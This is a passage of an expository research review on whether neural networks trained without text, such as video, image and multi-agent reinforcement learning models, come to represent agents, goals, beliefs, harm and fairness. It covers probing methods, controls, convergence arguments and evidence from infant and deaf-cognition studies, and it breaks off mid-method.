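# Whether AI models trained without text learn social and evaluative concepts

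## The question, the training data and what counts as evidence

Text-free training means training a neural network on images, video, movement or interaction data with no words, not even as captions or labels. Language models learn a good deal about people from text in which people have already described who wanted what and who wronged whom. A network trained without text lacks these descriptions, but it may still learn to represent other agents, their aims and beliefs, and perhaps even harm and unfairness. Whether it does is a question for computer vision, robotics, and the psychology of infants and animals, which supplied many of the tests.

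A short animation might show a red shape moving toward the corner of a box and a green shape sliding into its path. When red takes another route, green blocks it again. Most adults would say that green is hindering red. A network trained only on video receives the same pixels, but it may encode only two patches whose movements are correlated. The question is whether any part of its internal activity represents hindering.

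Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, ran something close to this test. They used V-JEPA 2.1, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of video clips, and showed it animations from PHASE. This is a set of 500 clips in which two simulated agents, drawn as plain shapes, pursue goals among walls and movable objects. They froze the network, trained a simple classifier on its internal activity for 400 clips, and used the classifier to sort the other 100 into friendly, neutral and adversarial. It got 55% right, compared with 33% for random guessing. After they tuned the network on people's judgements of which of three everyday social videos was the odd one out, accuracy rose to 81%.

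The 55% is less impressive than a comparison with 33% suggests. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PHASE has 200 friendly, 192 adversarial and 108 neutral clips, so a classifier that always answered "friendly" would score about 40% if the test clips keep that mix. With 100 test clips, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The network therefore picks up something about the relation between the shapes, but that could be hindering, a jerky style of movement, or just how close together the shapes stay. Garcia and Isik take the 81% to mean that the information was already latent in the network. This is plausible, since they changed under 2% of its parameters and showed it no moving shapes during tuning. But the tuning drew on people's sense of social similarity, so the 81% no longer measures what video alone teaches.

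### What the networks learn from

Most image and video models of this kind rely on self-supervised learning, in which the target is part of the data itself. SimCLR, DINO and similar image models are trained to produce nearly the same internal code for two altered versions of a picture, such as cropped or recoloured copies. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks of both types on two billion web images. Still pictures show faces, postures and wounds, but they can convey goals only through a static pose.

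Video adds movement. V-JEPA 2, the predecessor of the model in the opening case, learned from over a million hours of it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into small blocks, dropped some of them, and minimised

$$\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \|_1$$

Here $y$ is the full clip and $x$ is the clip with blocks missing. The encoder $E_\theta$ turns a clip into vectors, and the predictor $P_\phi$ predicts the vectors of the missing blocks. $\Delta_y$ marks where those blocks are. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, and sg stops the training error from altering that target. Without the slow copy and sg, the network could bring the error to zero by giving every clip the same vectors. Nothing in the formula refers to agents, so whatever the network encodes about them is there because it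 helped, directly or by accident, to predict the missing blocks.

Robot logs pair video with the commands sent to the motors. Assran and colleagues froze their video encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This network learned to predict the encoder's code for the next frame from the frames so far, the arm's position and its next action. Robot logs mostly show one arm and the things it picks up. Driving logs include more agents, because they record the tracks of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The usual task is to predict where each of these will be a few seconds later.

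In multi-agent reinforcement learning there is no recording at all. Several agents act in a shared simulated world, and each agent $i$ adjusts its behaviour to raise its own expected total reward,

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t^1$ to $a_t^n$ are the actions of all $n$ agents, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. Because the reward $r_i$ depends on everyone's actions, the aims of the others matter to agent $i$. They need not be what it learns, though. Agents that always train together can fit one another's habits, which is known as co-adaptation, and the skill then collapses with an unfamiliar partner.

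### Where language gets back in

Few of these networks are entirely free of language. Language leakage is human verbal knowledge that enters a supposedly text-free model, and its simplest form is the category label. A network trained to sort photographs into named categories is given a human way of dividing up the world. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, count such labels as a linguistic confound and reserve the term "unimodal vision" for models that learn from images by self-supervision. Captions bring in more language than labels do, and models such as CLIP learn from them directly, by making the encoding of a picture more similar to the encoding of the sentence that describes it.

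Language can also enter less obviously, through the choice of data. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), crowd workers received sentence templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and filmed themselves acting them out. The words therefore came before the video in all 108,499 clips, which cover 174 labels. V-JEPA 2 was trained partly on a later version of this dataset. Assran and colleagues also filtered their largest source, a huge pool of YouTube video, by retrieving scenes that resembled four existing datasets of human activities, including this one. The filter reduced the amount of cartoons and clip art, the material closest to moving shapes.

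Fan and colleagues took their "language-free" images from a collection of image–text pairs and discarded the text. Many of the images still contain writing, and training on a higher share of such images made the networks better at tasks that involve reading charts and documents. They also tested the networks on question answering with an eight-billion-parameter language model attached, so the tests introduced language too.

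When agents are trained by reward, the reward itself can introduce human social concepts. If a designer reduces each agent's reward whenever shares are unequal, the reward already includes a view of fairness. If the agents then split things evenly, the optimisation worked, but that is little evidence of whether they would have learned fairness without the penalty.

Some of these leaks weaken the evidence more than others. If the training objective includes labels or captions, the network is trained on which scenes belong together as "fighting". Data selection only affects how often fights appear, and the network still has to find what they have in common. A positive result from a self-supervised video model with curated data should therefore get most of the weight of a result without any leaks, and a good deal more than one from a classifier trained on action names.

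### Six concepts and how to test for them

"Intention" and "harm" are vague words, and a network can seem to have either concept if the test isn't strict. For each concept in the table, the last column gives two scenes that look similar but differ in that concept.

| Concept | Working definition | Scenes to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Something that starts its own movement and adjusts it to bring about an outcome | A ball follows a bend in its track; a shape leaves its straight path to get round a wall |
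| Goal | The outcome an agent's actions tend towards, from different starting points and past different obstacles | After the ball moves, a shape takes a new route to the ball; a shape repeats its old route to the empty spot |
| Intention | A goal together with the plan for reaching it, which leaves out mere side effects | A shape bumps another while rushing to a corner; a shape swerves in order to bump it |
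| Belief | What an agent takes to be so, whether or not it is | The ball changes boxes in front of the agent; the ball changes boxes while the agent is behind a wall |
| Harm | A setback to someone's interests | A shove drives a shape away from its target; the same shove carries it there |
| Fairness | How the outcomes of two or more parties compare, given what each put in | An equal split after equal work; an equal split after one party did all of it |

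Agent, goal, intention and belief are social concepts, used to describe what something is or what it is trying to do. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Harm and fairness are evaluative concepts, used to describe how well or badly things are going for someone. In PHASE, hindering is a social concept. Ying and colleagues built it into the simulator as one of 36 possible goals, for example to keep the other agent away from a given corner, and the label "adversarial" means that two goals clash, not that anyone is worse off. Similarly, a network that plays a predator in a chasing game benefits from tracking where the prey is trying to go, but the game gives it no reason to represent capture as bad for the prey.

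Evaluative concepts such as harm, however, depend on social ones. Harm requires someone to be harmed, so a claim that a network represents harm is doubtful if there is no evidence that it represents agents.

Predicting what viewers like can also be mistaken for having an evaluative concept. Conwell and colleagues took 900 photographs, each with a beauty rating averaged over a hundred or more people, and predicted the ratings by linear regression on the internal activity of self-supervised image models. The best model accounted for about 75% of the variance that any model could explain, and none had been trained on ratings. A similar result for ratings of unpleasantness would not show that image models represent harm, because ratings measure viewers' reactions. Write $R(x)$ for the average liking of scene $x$, and $H(x,i)$ for how bad the events in $x$ are for individual $i$. When a thief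 runs off with a purse, $H$ is positive for the owner and negative for the thief, but $R$ gives only one number for the whole scene. Liking can also differ from harm, since maggots on rotten meat repel people but hurt nobody, while a smiling couple signing a ruinous loan makes a pleasant picture. A network could predict $R$ rather well from blood, gloom and clutter. Evidence about harm has to come from scenes that viewers like equally but that differ in who is harmed, if anyone.

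### Linear probes and their controls

The tool in the PHASE experiment was a linear probe, a simple model that someone fits afterwards to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of activity at one layer when the input is $x$. The probe predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ chosen to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w\cdot h(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

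The $y_i$ are the values to recover, such as human ratings or facts known from the simulator, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. For categories, the probe computes one such score per category and picks the highest. The network stays frozen, and the probe is tested only on examples that were not used to fit it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. A successful probe shows that the information is decodable, whether or not the network uses it.

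The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out in a summary of the debate, a flexible enough decoder recovers any property that can be computed from the input. We would then credit the network with the decoder's work. Even a weighted sum is very flexible when the vectors are long. The version of V-JEPA 2.1 in the opening case is of a standard type whose layers are 768 numbers wide, and with 400 training clips, a probe on that many numbers can usually fit any labelling of those clips. A probe's score therefore means little without something to compare it with.

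One comparison is to fit the same sort of probe to the raw input, either the pixels or the positions and speeds of the shapes. If that probe does as well as the one fitted to the network, the network has added nothing. Garcia and Isik cite a result close to this comparison. SocialGNN, a network that works from the exact positions and velocities in PHASE, classifies the clips with 76% accuracy, far above the frozen video model. It is not a strict control, because it is more powerful than a linear probe and was trained on the task. Still, the positions and velocities alone evidently contain much of the information needed to classify the clips, and training on video had not made that information easy to extract.

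Another comparison is with an untrained copy of the network, which has random weights and sometimes scores almost as well. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports probes on a network that designs molecules. For drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and an untrained one 0.581 on the same 32,054 molecules, and the untrained network was at most 0.036 behind on any property. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed it in some way that the probes did not detect. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models, probes for comparisons between numbers already scored 0.86 to 0.89 before training began.

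The remaining control checks the probe itself. It refits the probe after shuffling the training labels, leaving the network's activity and the test labels unchanged, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026). Whatever the probe still scores is not due to the concept. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the shuffled score on a yes-or-no task stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probe came close to 100%. Shuffled probes can score further from chance, as in *Learning to Read Out*, where one reached 0.585 against a chance level of 0.5.

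A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. The network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or at a layer that nobody probed.

### Four levels of evidence

Decoding a concept from a network is the weakest of several kinds of evidence about that concept. The findings on text-free models fall into four levels.

1. The information is decodable: a probe reads it from new examples better than shuffled labels would allow.
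2. It is more explicit in the network than in the input: the same kind of probe does better on the trained network than on the raw data or an untrained copy.
3. The network uses it: changing the internal representation changes what the network does, in the way the supposed content predicts.
4. It carries over to agents and settings that were absent from training.

The second and third levels follow the criteria in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) for saying that a network contains a "world model". The paper counts a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input can do what the probe does from the network's internal state. It adds the condition that the training task should not already demand the answer, which matters for leakage. For example, a network trained to label clips "adversarial" will encode that distinction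 somewhere, so we learn nothing new by finding it there.

To show that a probe can find information a network doesn't use, Li and colleagues imagine a network whose internal state has two halves. One half contains a detailed model of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the other half. A probe would find that model even though it doesn't affect the output. Researchers can rule this out by changing the internal state and checking whether the output changes. In a well-known case that Li and colleagues discuss, researchers found a single unit, in a network trained on product reviews, that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. For the blocking shapes, the matching experiment would shift the internal state from "friendly" to "adversarial" and check whether the network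 then predicts that green will cut red off.

Researchers can also delete a representation, or disable whole groups of units, and look for a loss of skill. But removing a single direction "is not a necessity test", in the words of the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, because other directions may carry the same information. Researchers have to fit a new probe after the deletion to find out whether they do.

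A learned concept can carry over to new conditions to varying degrees. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes a scale from pure memorisation to a compact internal model that predicts well across a wide range of conditions. He expects most deep networks to fall in between, with competence spread over fragments that are each reliable within a limited range of conditions. For social concepts, the informative tests are whether they carry over to new bodies, new layouts and partners from a different training run.

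Behaviour can reach the fourth level even if no one has examined the network's internals, so the levels don't strictly build on one another. For example, a population of agents may cooperate with strangers while the internal cause remains unknown. Surprise tests, which compare a model's prediction error on an expected and an unexpected event, also don't require examining the internals.

### Rules that mimic concepts

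Behaviour that carries over to new cases can still depend on something other than the concept being tested, as researchers studying animal minds found long before anyone probed a neural network. Suppose a low-ranking animal can take one of two pieces of food, A or B, while a dominant rival nearby will seize any food it notices. The animal might follow a sight rule and avoid food the rival sees, or follow a face rule and avoid food the rival faces. The face rule is a behaviour rule, a learned link from visible cues to actions that gives the right answer without representing any mental state.

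Suppose an animal is choosing between two pieces of food, A and B, near a rival. It may avoid food the rival is facing (the face rule) or food the rival can see (the sight rule). If the rival faces one piece with its back to the other, the animal should take the piece behind the rival under either rule, so even a thousand such trials couldn't distinguish the two. The predictions differ when the rival faces both pieces but an opaque board hides A from it. The animal should then choose at random under the face rule, but take A under the sight rule. If it takes A in eighteen trials out of twenty, the face rule can be rejected.

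That does not yet establish the sight rule, because another geometric rule, "Avoid food that has a clear line to the rival's eyes", also favours A. Comparative psychologists have proposed a way to separate the two. The animal first wears two pairs of goggles, one clear and one opaque, which look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. The rival then wears one of the pairs. The geometry is the same whichever pair it wears, so only an animal that applies its own experience of not seeing to the rival will treat the rival as harmless when it wears the opaque pair.

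A sceptic can always explain behaviour with a longer rule instead of a mental state. With animals, the rule eventually becomes less believable than the mental state, because the animal would have had to learn it from few occasions. This argument is weaker for networks, which train on millions of examples and can store a great many rules. A behaviour rule can be decodable, explicit and in use, and it will carry over to every scene in which the cue and the concept still occur together. The fourth level of evidence therefore depends heavily on which new settings the tester picks.

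In some PHASE clips, for example, two agents pull the same object towards different corners. Ying and colleagues report that SocialGNN often classified these clips as collaboration and got the relation between the agents wrong in every one. Its error fits the rule "shapes that move along with the same object are friends", which works well on clips in which the agents do cooperate. The error would have gone unnoticed without the clips in which they compete.

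Research on infants has had the same trouble with an evaluative concept. In a 2007 experiment, infants of six and ten months watched a puppet fail to climb a hill while one character bumped it up and another bumped it down. The infants then reached for the helper, which they seemed to judge good. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers the simpler explanation that infants favour whatever they associate with an eye-catching event, such as the climber bouncing at the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber gazed towards its goal, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference. Later, a coordinated study across many laboratories, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found evidence that infants have no preference for helpers in the hill scene, or at least that the preference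 is weaker or develops later than the early work implied. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* then reported a preference in older infants, using a different scene and measuring looking instead of reaching. Infants themselves may not prefer the helper in the hill scene, which matters to anyone adapting it to test a network.

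## Theoretical reasons for and against expecting these concepts without text

Two general arguments suggest that a network could learn social concepts without text. The first is that capable models come to represent the world in the same way, whatever data they learn from. The second is that a moving agent's goal is the most compact explanation of its path, so a network that has to predict or outplay agents benefits from representing their goals. Both arguments are more convincing for goals than for beliefs, and neither gives much reason to expect concepts of harm or fairness.

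### The argument from convergence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Images, video, records of movement and text are all traces of one world.
2. As models become more capable, they come to represent that world alike, whichever traces they learn from.
3. Social facts, such as who is chasing whom, leave regular traces in pixels and movements.
4. Capable models trained without text will therefore represent social facts much as models trained on text do.

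*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that all data reflects one underlying world and that models converge on a representation of it. The paper's experiments concern scenes, captions and colours, so the claim about social facts is an addition.

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues looked at neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions. For picture $i$, let $N^{\text{img}}(i)$ be the $k$ pictures whose vectors lie closest to it in the vision model, and let $N^{\text{txt}}(i)$ be the $k$ items whose captions lie closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average overlap,

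$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N^{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

Two models with all the same neighbours score 1, and two unrelated models score about $k/n$. With $n = 1{,}024$ Wikipedia pictures and $k = 10$, chance is about 0.01. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score only reached 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement lowered by noise or poor agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

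They offer several reasons why models should converge. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised case. A contrastive learner is trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best solution gives observations $a$ and $b$ vectors that satisfy

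$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a raised fist appears in 1% of moments, a flinch in 2%, and both in 0.5%. They occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 3.2. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the words for fist and flinch have the same probabilities as the pictures, so a text model and a video model arrive at the same number.

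Social facts break this one-to-one condition in two ways. First, people write about fights and leave out the many occasions when nobody fights, so the probabilities in text differ from those in video. Second, different social facts can look the same. An agent who believes the ball is in the left box may look the same as one who believes it is in the right box. Video has an advantage over photographs here because it can show the agent seeing or missing the ball being moved, and later searching for it. The premise that social facts leave regular traces is therefore plausible for goals, which show throughout a movement, but for beliefs it requires clips long enough to include both moments. Huh and colleagues concede that no image could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information.

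### How the hypothesis has fared

Later tests have narrowed the claim that models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider vectors raise some similarity scores by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They estimated both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After they corrected for these effects, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still tended to place the same items near each other.

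Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then showed that agreement about nearest neighbours depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car in both models simply because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in the small collection but only 0.8% in one of 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared between 35% and 62%. Agreement between images and text held steady when the comparison covered the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. A smaller test with video and text gave the same pattern. Vision and language models thus share broad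 categories but arrange the items within them differently.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the original claim. When the captions were detailed and written by people, newer language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge still matched a vision model more closely. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the noisy Wikipedia captions. The best pairs of a vision model and a language model scored above 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. But these scores again come from 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they don't answer the objection about fine distinctions. However, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure shared by vision and language models does reflect subtle distinctions in human judgements.

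The difference between coarse and fine agreement is important for social concepts. A clip in which green helps red and a clip in which green blocks red can have the same shapes, box and ball, so any coarse grouping would put them together. The tests so far give reason to expect a text-free model to separate people from furniture, but much less reason to expect it to separate friends from enemies. None of the tests measured agreement about social relations.

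There is also some evidence that learning to predict the results of actions can make networks more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors on top of several frozen image encoders in five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze, pushing an object and handling rope. Predictors built on three families of transformer encoders became more similar during training, although one of those families had learned from captions. Predictors built on ResNet, an older design, remained dissimilar. The effect therefore depended on network design, and the tasks involved no other agents. Design can also produce similarity without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, untrained networks were more similar to one another than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure.

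### What agreement between models leaves open

Even if a video model and a language model agreed closely on clips of hindering, we would not know that either represents hindering. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis to the disjunction problem in philosophy. A state that responds both to hindering and to mere closeness could have the content "hindering" or the content "hindering or closeness". A second network that responds to the same mixture would agree with the first perfectly, so their agreement can't show which content the state has. *Reality and Practice* makes a related point about the proof, whose endpoint is a statistic about which data occur together. Such a statistic may closely track a social fact, but it may equally track whatever usually accompanies that fact.

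A high overall score can also depend on one broad contrast, such as that between concrete and abstract words. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that the similarity between language models and human judgements of words depended critically on how concrete the words were. Harm and fairness are fairly abstract, so a good average over mostly concrete items would be weak evidence about them.

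Another objection, made in the online essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, is that models converge on the world as people have measured and recorded it, and that adding more datasets doesn't remove this filter. The filter probably helps models learn social concepts, because people film quarrels, weddings and football matches far more often than empty fields. If a video model learns about rivalry, that is partly because people are interested in rivalry and film it, even if no caption mentions it.

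### The argument from usefulness

The other argument draws on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and needs no comparison with language models. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he discussed systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that such ascriptions pick out something real because the behaviour would take far longer to describe without them.

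Describing an agent's moves by their goal can take fewer bits than listing them. Suppose an agent crosses an open grid in ten moves, six to the right and four up, and arrives at a red square. There are four directions, so each move takes 2 bits to list and all ten take 20. The same trip can be described as "goes to the red square by the shortest path". If there are eight coloured squares, naming the red one takes 3 bits, and identifying which of the 210 shortest paths the agent took requires another 7.7 bits. The rule for finding shortest paths also has to be stored once, which we can suppose takes 100 bits. The table gives the total number of bits when the agent makes similar trips to the same square from different starting points.

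| Trips observed | List of moves (bits) | Goal and shortest path (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 111 |
| 9 | 180 | 172 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 874 |

Recording the list of moves takes less information than recording the goal for a single trip, but more from the ninth trip on. The goal also predicts behaviour in situations that aren't on any list. If someone builds a wall across the usual route, the old moves lead into the wall, while "goes to the red square by the shortest path" predicts the way round. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used this idea to model human observers. In their model, an observer assumes that agents act roughly rationally, infers their goal from their movements, and then predicts what they will do when the obstacles change.

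*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of description from behaviour alone. A "device" is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something described by the function it optimises. In the grid, a device that moves at random produces this exact path with probability $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million. An agent that picks one of the eight squares and then one of the 210 paths produces it with probability 1/1,680. The path therefore favours the agent over the random device by about 600 to 1, but another device might fit the path better. If the path were six moves right followed by four up, the device "right six times, then up four times" would explain it as well as the agent does, and only further trips or a new wall could distinguish the two.

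Goals can also be ascribed too easily. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out that any behaviour can look rational given a suitable choice of trivial beliefs. For example, a stone could be said to want to lie exactly where it lies. Comparing the length in bits of a goal and the behaviour it explains rules out some of these cases, since the goal "to make precisely these ten moves" takes as long to state as the moves themselves. However, these lengths depend on the code used to write them, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether there is any principled line between agents and non-agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with probing for them inside a model.

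The usefulness argument requires only that some systems be much easier to predict as agents, so it does not depend on a sharp line between agents and other systems. A more serious problem is that a network may not learn the description that an observer finds useful. A shape's position and speed are usually enough to predict its movement over the next tenth of a second. Its goal starts to matter when it turns, or when the prediction is for several seconds ahead. Even then, the rule "each step brings the shape closer to red" predicts the whole path on an open grid without reference to a plan, and fails only when a wall forces the shape to move away from red first. If the training data contain few such detours, learning more than this rule would improve a network's predictions very little.

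Competition gives a stronger reason to expect a model to represent goals, as with the predator that benefits from tracking its prey's goal. But Huh and colleagues exclude specialised systems, such as agents trained in one game, from their argument, since these may do best with shortcuts that work only in their own domain. The pressure to represent goals is thus strongest in narrow competitive training, while the pressure towards a representation shared with other models is strongest in broad training on varied data, so the two arguments should not be combined as if both applied with full force to the same network.

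### From goals to harm and fairness

Neither argument extends easily to evaluative concepts. Distinguishing harmful events from harmless ones improves a network's predictions only when the harm changes what happens next. A broken leg changes how someone walks for weeks, so a video model can predict better by encoding the injury, at least as a change in gait. But when a pickpocket takes a wallet unnoticed, the owner keeps walking as before, and the correct prediction for the next few seconds of video is the same as after a harmless brush against a coat.

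When harm has visible effects, they often come through the victim's reaction, and a network could learn to expect the reaction without representing the harm. Events followed by crying or retaliation include many harms, but they also include vaccinations and exclude slow poisoning. Representing fairness requires even more, because the network would have to remember who did the work, perhaps minutes before the reward is split. If everyone quietly accepts an unequal split, representing the inequality doesn't help the network predict what happens next. It does help if other agents refuse unfair splits or punish those who make them, though even then the network may learn only which splits lead to refusal or punishment.

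*Representing Beauty* (2025) extends the idea of convergence to beauty, an evaluative concept in the ordinary sense. Even if models did converge on beauty, that would show little about whether they converge on harm, which depends on interests that an image may not show.

There is a further gap between representing what others value and valuing it. Let $V_j$ measure how well things are going for agent $j$, and suppose agent $i$ chooses its actions to maximise

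$$r_i + \alpha V_j$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward. If $\alpha$ is positive, agent $i$ cares about $j$. If it is zero, $i$ is indifferent, and if it is negative, $i$ is spiteful. An accurate representation of $V_j$ can be useful in every case. A helper needs it to help, a torturer needs it to hurt, and an indifferent rival can use it to predict what $j$ will do. Training on prediction alone doesn't set $\alpha$, because it penalises a wrong forecast of a cruel act and of a kind one in the same way. Training by reward gives agent $i$ a reason to protect $j$ only if the designer includes $j$'s losses in $r_i$, or if those losses eventually cost $i$ something.

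A network can have an evaluative concept despite this gap, because having the concept requires only the representation. But the gap limits what would follow from finding one. The essay on the limits of universality describes a hope, known in AI safety as "alignment by default", that a good enough model of the human world would contain an abstraction of human values. Even if it did, someone would still have to find that abstraction and make the system act on it.

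### The case that language matters

For beliefs, the main theoretical objection comes from psychology. In *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, Heyes and Frith compare working out what others think with reading print, since both recover meaning from signs and depend on dedicated areas of the brain. They suggest that infants have mechanisms for implicit mind reading, which produce accurate expectations about behaviour, but that explicit mind reading passes from one generation to the next through verbal instruction, much as literacy does. Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, extended the idea to imitation and language. If this is right, a network trained without text lacks the instruction from which children learn to reason explicitly about beliefs.

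Deaf children of hearing parents provide something close to a natural experiment, because many of them encounter a full sign language late. The standard measure is the false-belief task, in which one person puts an object somewhere, another moves it without the first person seeing, and the child has to say where the first person will look. Hearing children generally pass at about four. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children with delayed language are also delayed on these tasks, even when the tasks use as few words as possible, so trouble following the question cannot be the whole explanation. The children's vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as "she thinks that the ball is in the box" both predicted their success.

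Brain imaging provides similar evidence. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* included 12 deaf children whose first exposure to American Sign Language was delayed by up to seven years. In older children, one brain region responds selectively to stories about mental states. That region was less selective in this group, and resembled the same region in younger children with a similar amount of language experience.

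The closest human parallel to a text-free video model is a group of deaf adults who had never acquired a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures, known as homesign. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports that these adults had not developed an understanding of false beliefs, although they had watched other people all their lives. The comparison is imperfect because people without a shared language also miss most conversation and much schooling. Still, the result suggests that watching people is not enough to learn about false beliefs.

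Some of the evidence from deaf people counts against a role for early language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age of learning to sign did not predict scores on advanced tasks, such as reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. But the study kept participants who had failed the control questions, and it probably gave the tasks in writing, so it is weak evidence.

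The stronger reply comes from studies of where infants look. As *False belief understanding in deaf children* recounts, these suggest that children between 6 and 24 months already track false beliefs, long before they could have received verbal lessons about them. Researchers dispute whether the infants represent beliefs or rely on something simpler. Heyes and Frith can accept the results as implicit mind reading, but Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, reject the comparison with literacy, including the claim that mind reading varies between cultures as much as reading does. According to BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, if mind reading is an evolved ability, it is hard to explain why it varies between cultures and so often goes wrong, while accounts based on cultural learning have the opposite problem.

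If infants do track beliefs, that would show that a human child can do so without language, but not that a text-free network can. A child may have evolved mechanisms for interpreting what it sees, while a network that starts from random weights has only its training. The adults who used homesign presumably had the same mechanisms and decades of observation, and they still failed. In the network's favour, V-JEPA 2's million hours of video are equivalent to more than a century of continuous watching. A network also wouldn't have to explain anyone's belief to show the implicit kind of mind reading. It would only have to predict that the agent will search the box where the agent last saw the ball.

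## Image models and human ratings of feeling and harm

People have rated thousands of photographs for how pleasant, beautiful or morally wrong they find them. Researchers can run the same photographs through an image network and measure how well its internal activity predicts the ratings. Networks trained without text predict ratings of feeling fairly well. There is much less evidence on ratings of harm, and it comes from networks trained with labels or captions.

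### From features to predicted ratings

The method is a linear probe whose target is an average human rating. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, applied it to 180 networks in four steps:

1. They froze each network, showed it every photograph and recorded the activity at every layer.
2. If a layer produced very many numbers, they compressed them to 5,830 with a random projection, which keeps the distances between photographs almost unchanged.
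3. They set one photograph aside, fitted a regression to all the others, and predicted the rating of the one they had set aside. They repeated this for every photograph.
4. They correlated the predictions with the real ratings and corrected the result for disagreement among the raters.

The third step uses ridge regression, the usual fit for a linear probe with the penalty $\lambda$. For photograph $i$, the weights and the prediction are

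$$\hat\beta_{-i} = \big(P_{-i}^\top P_{-i} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} P_{-i}^\top Y_{-i}, \qquad \hat y_i = P_i\,\hat\beta_{-i}$$

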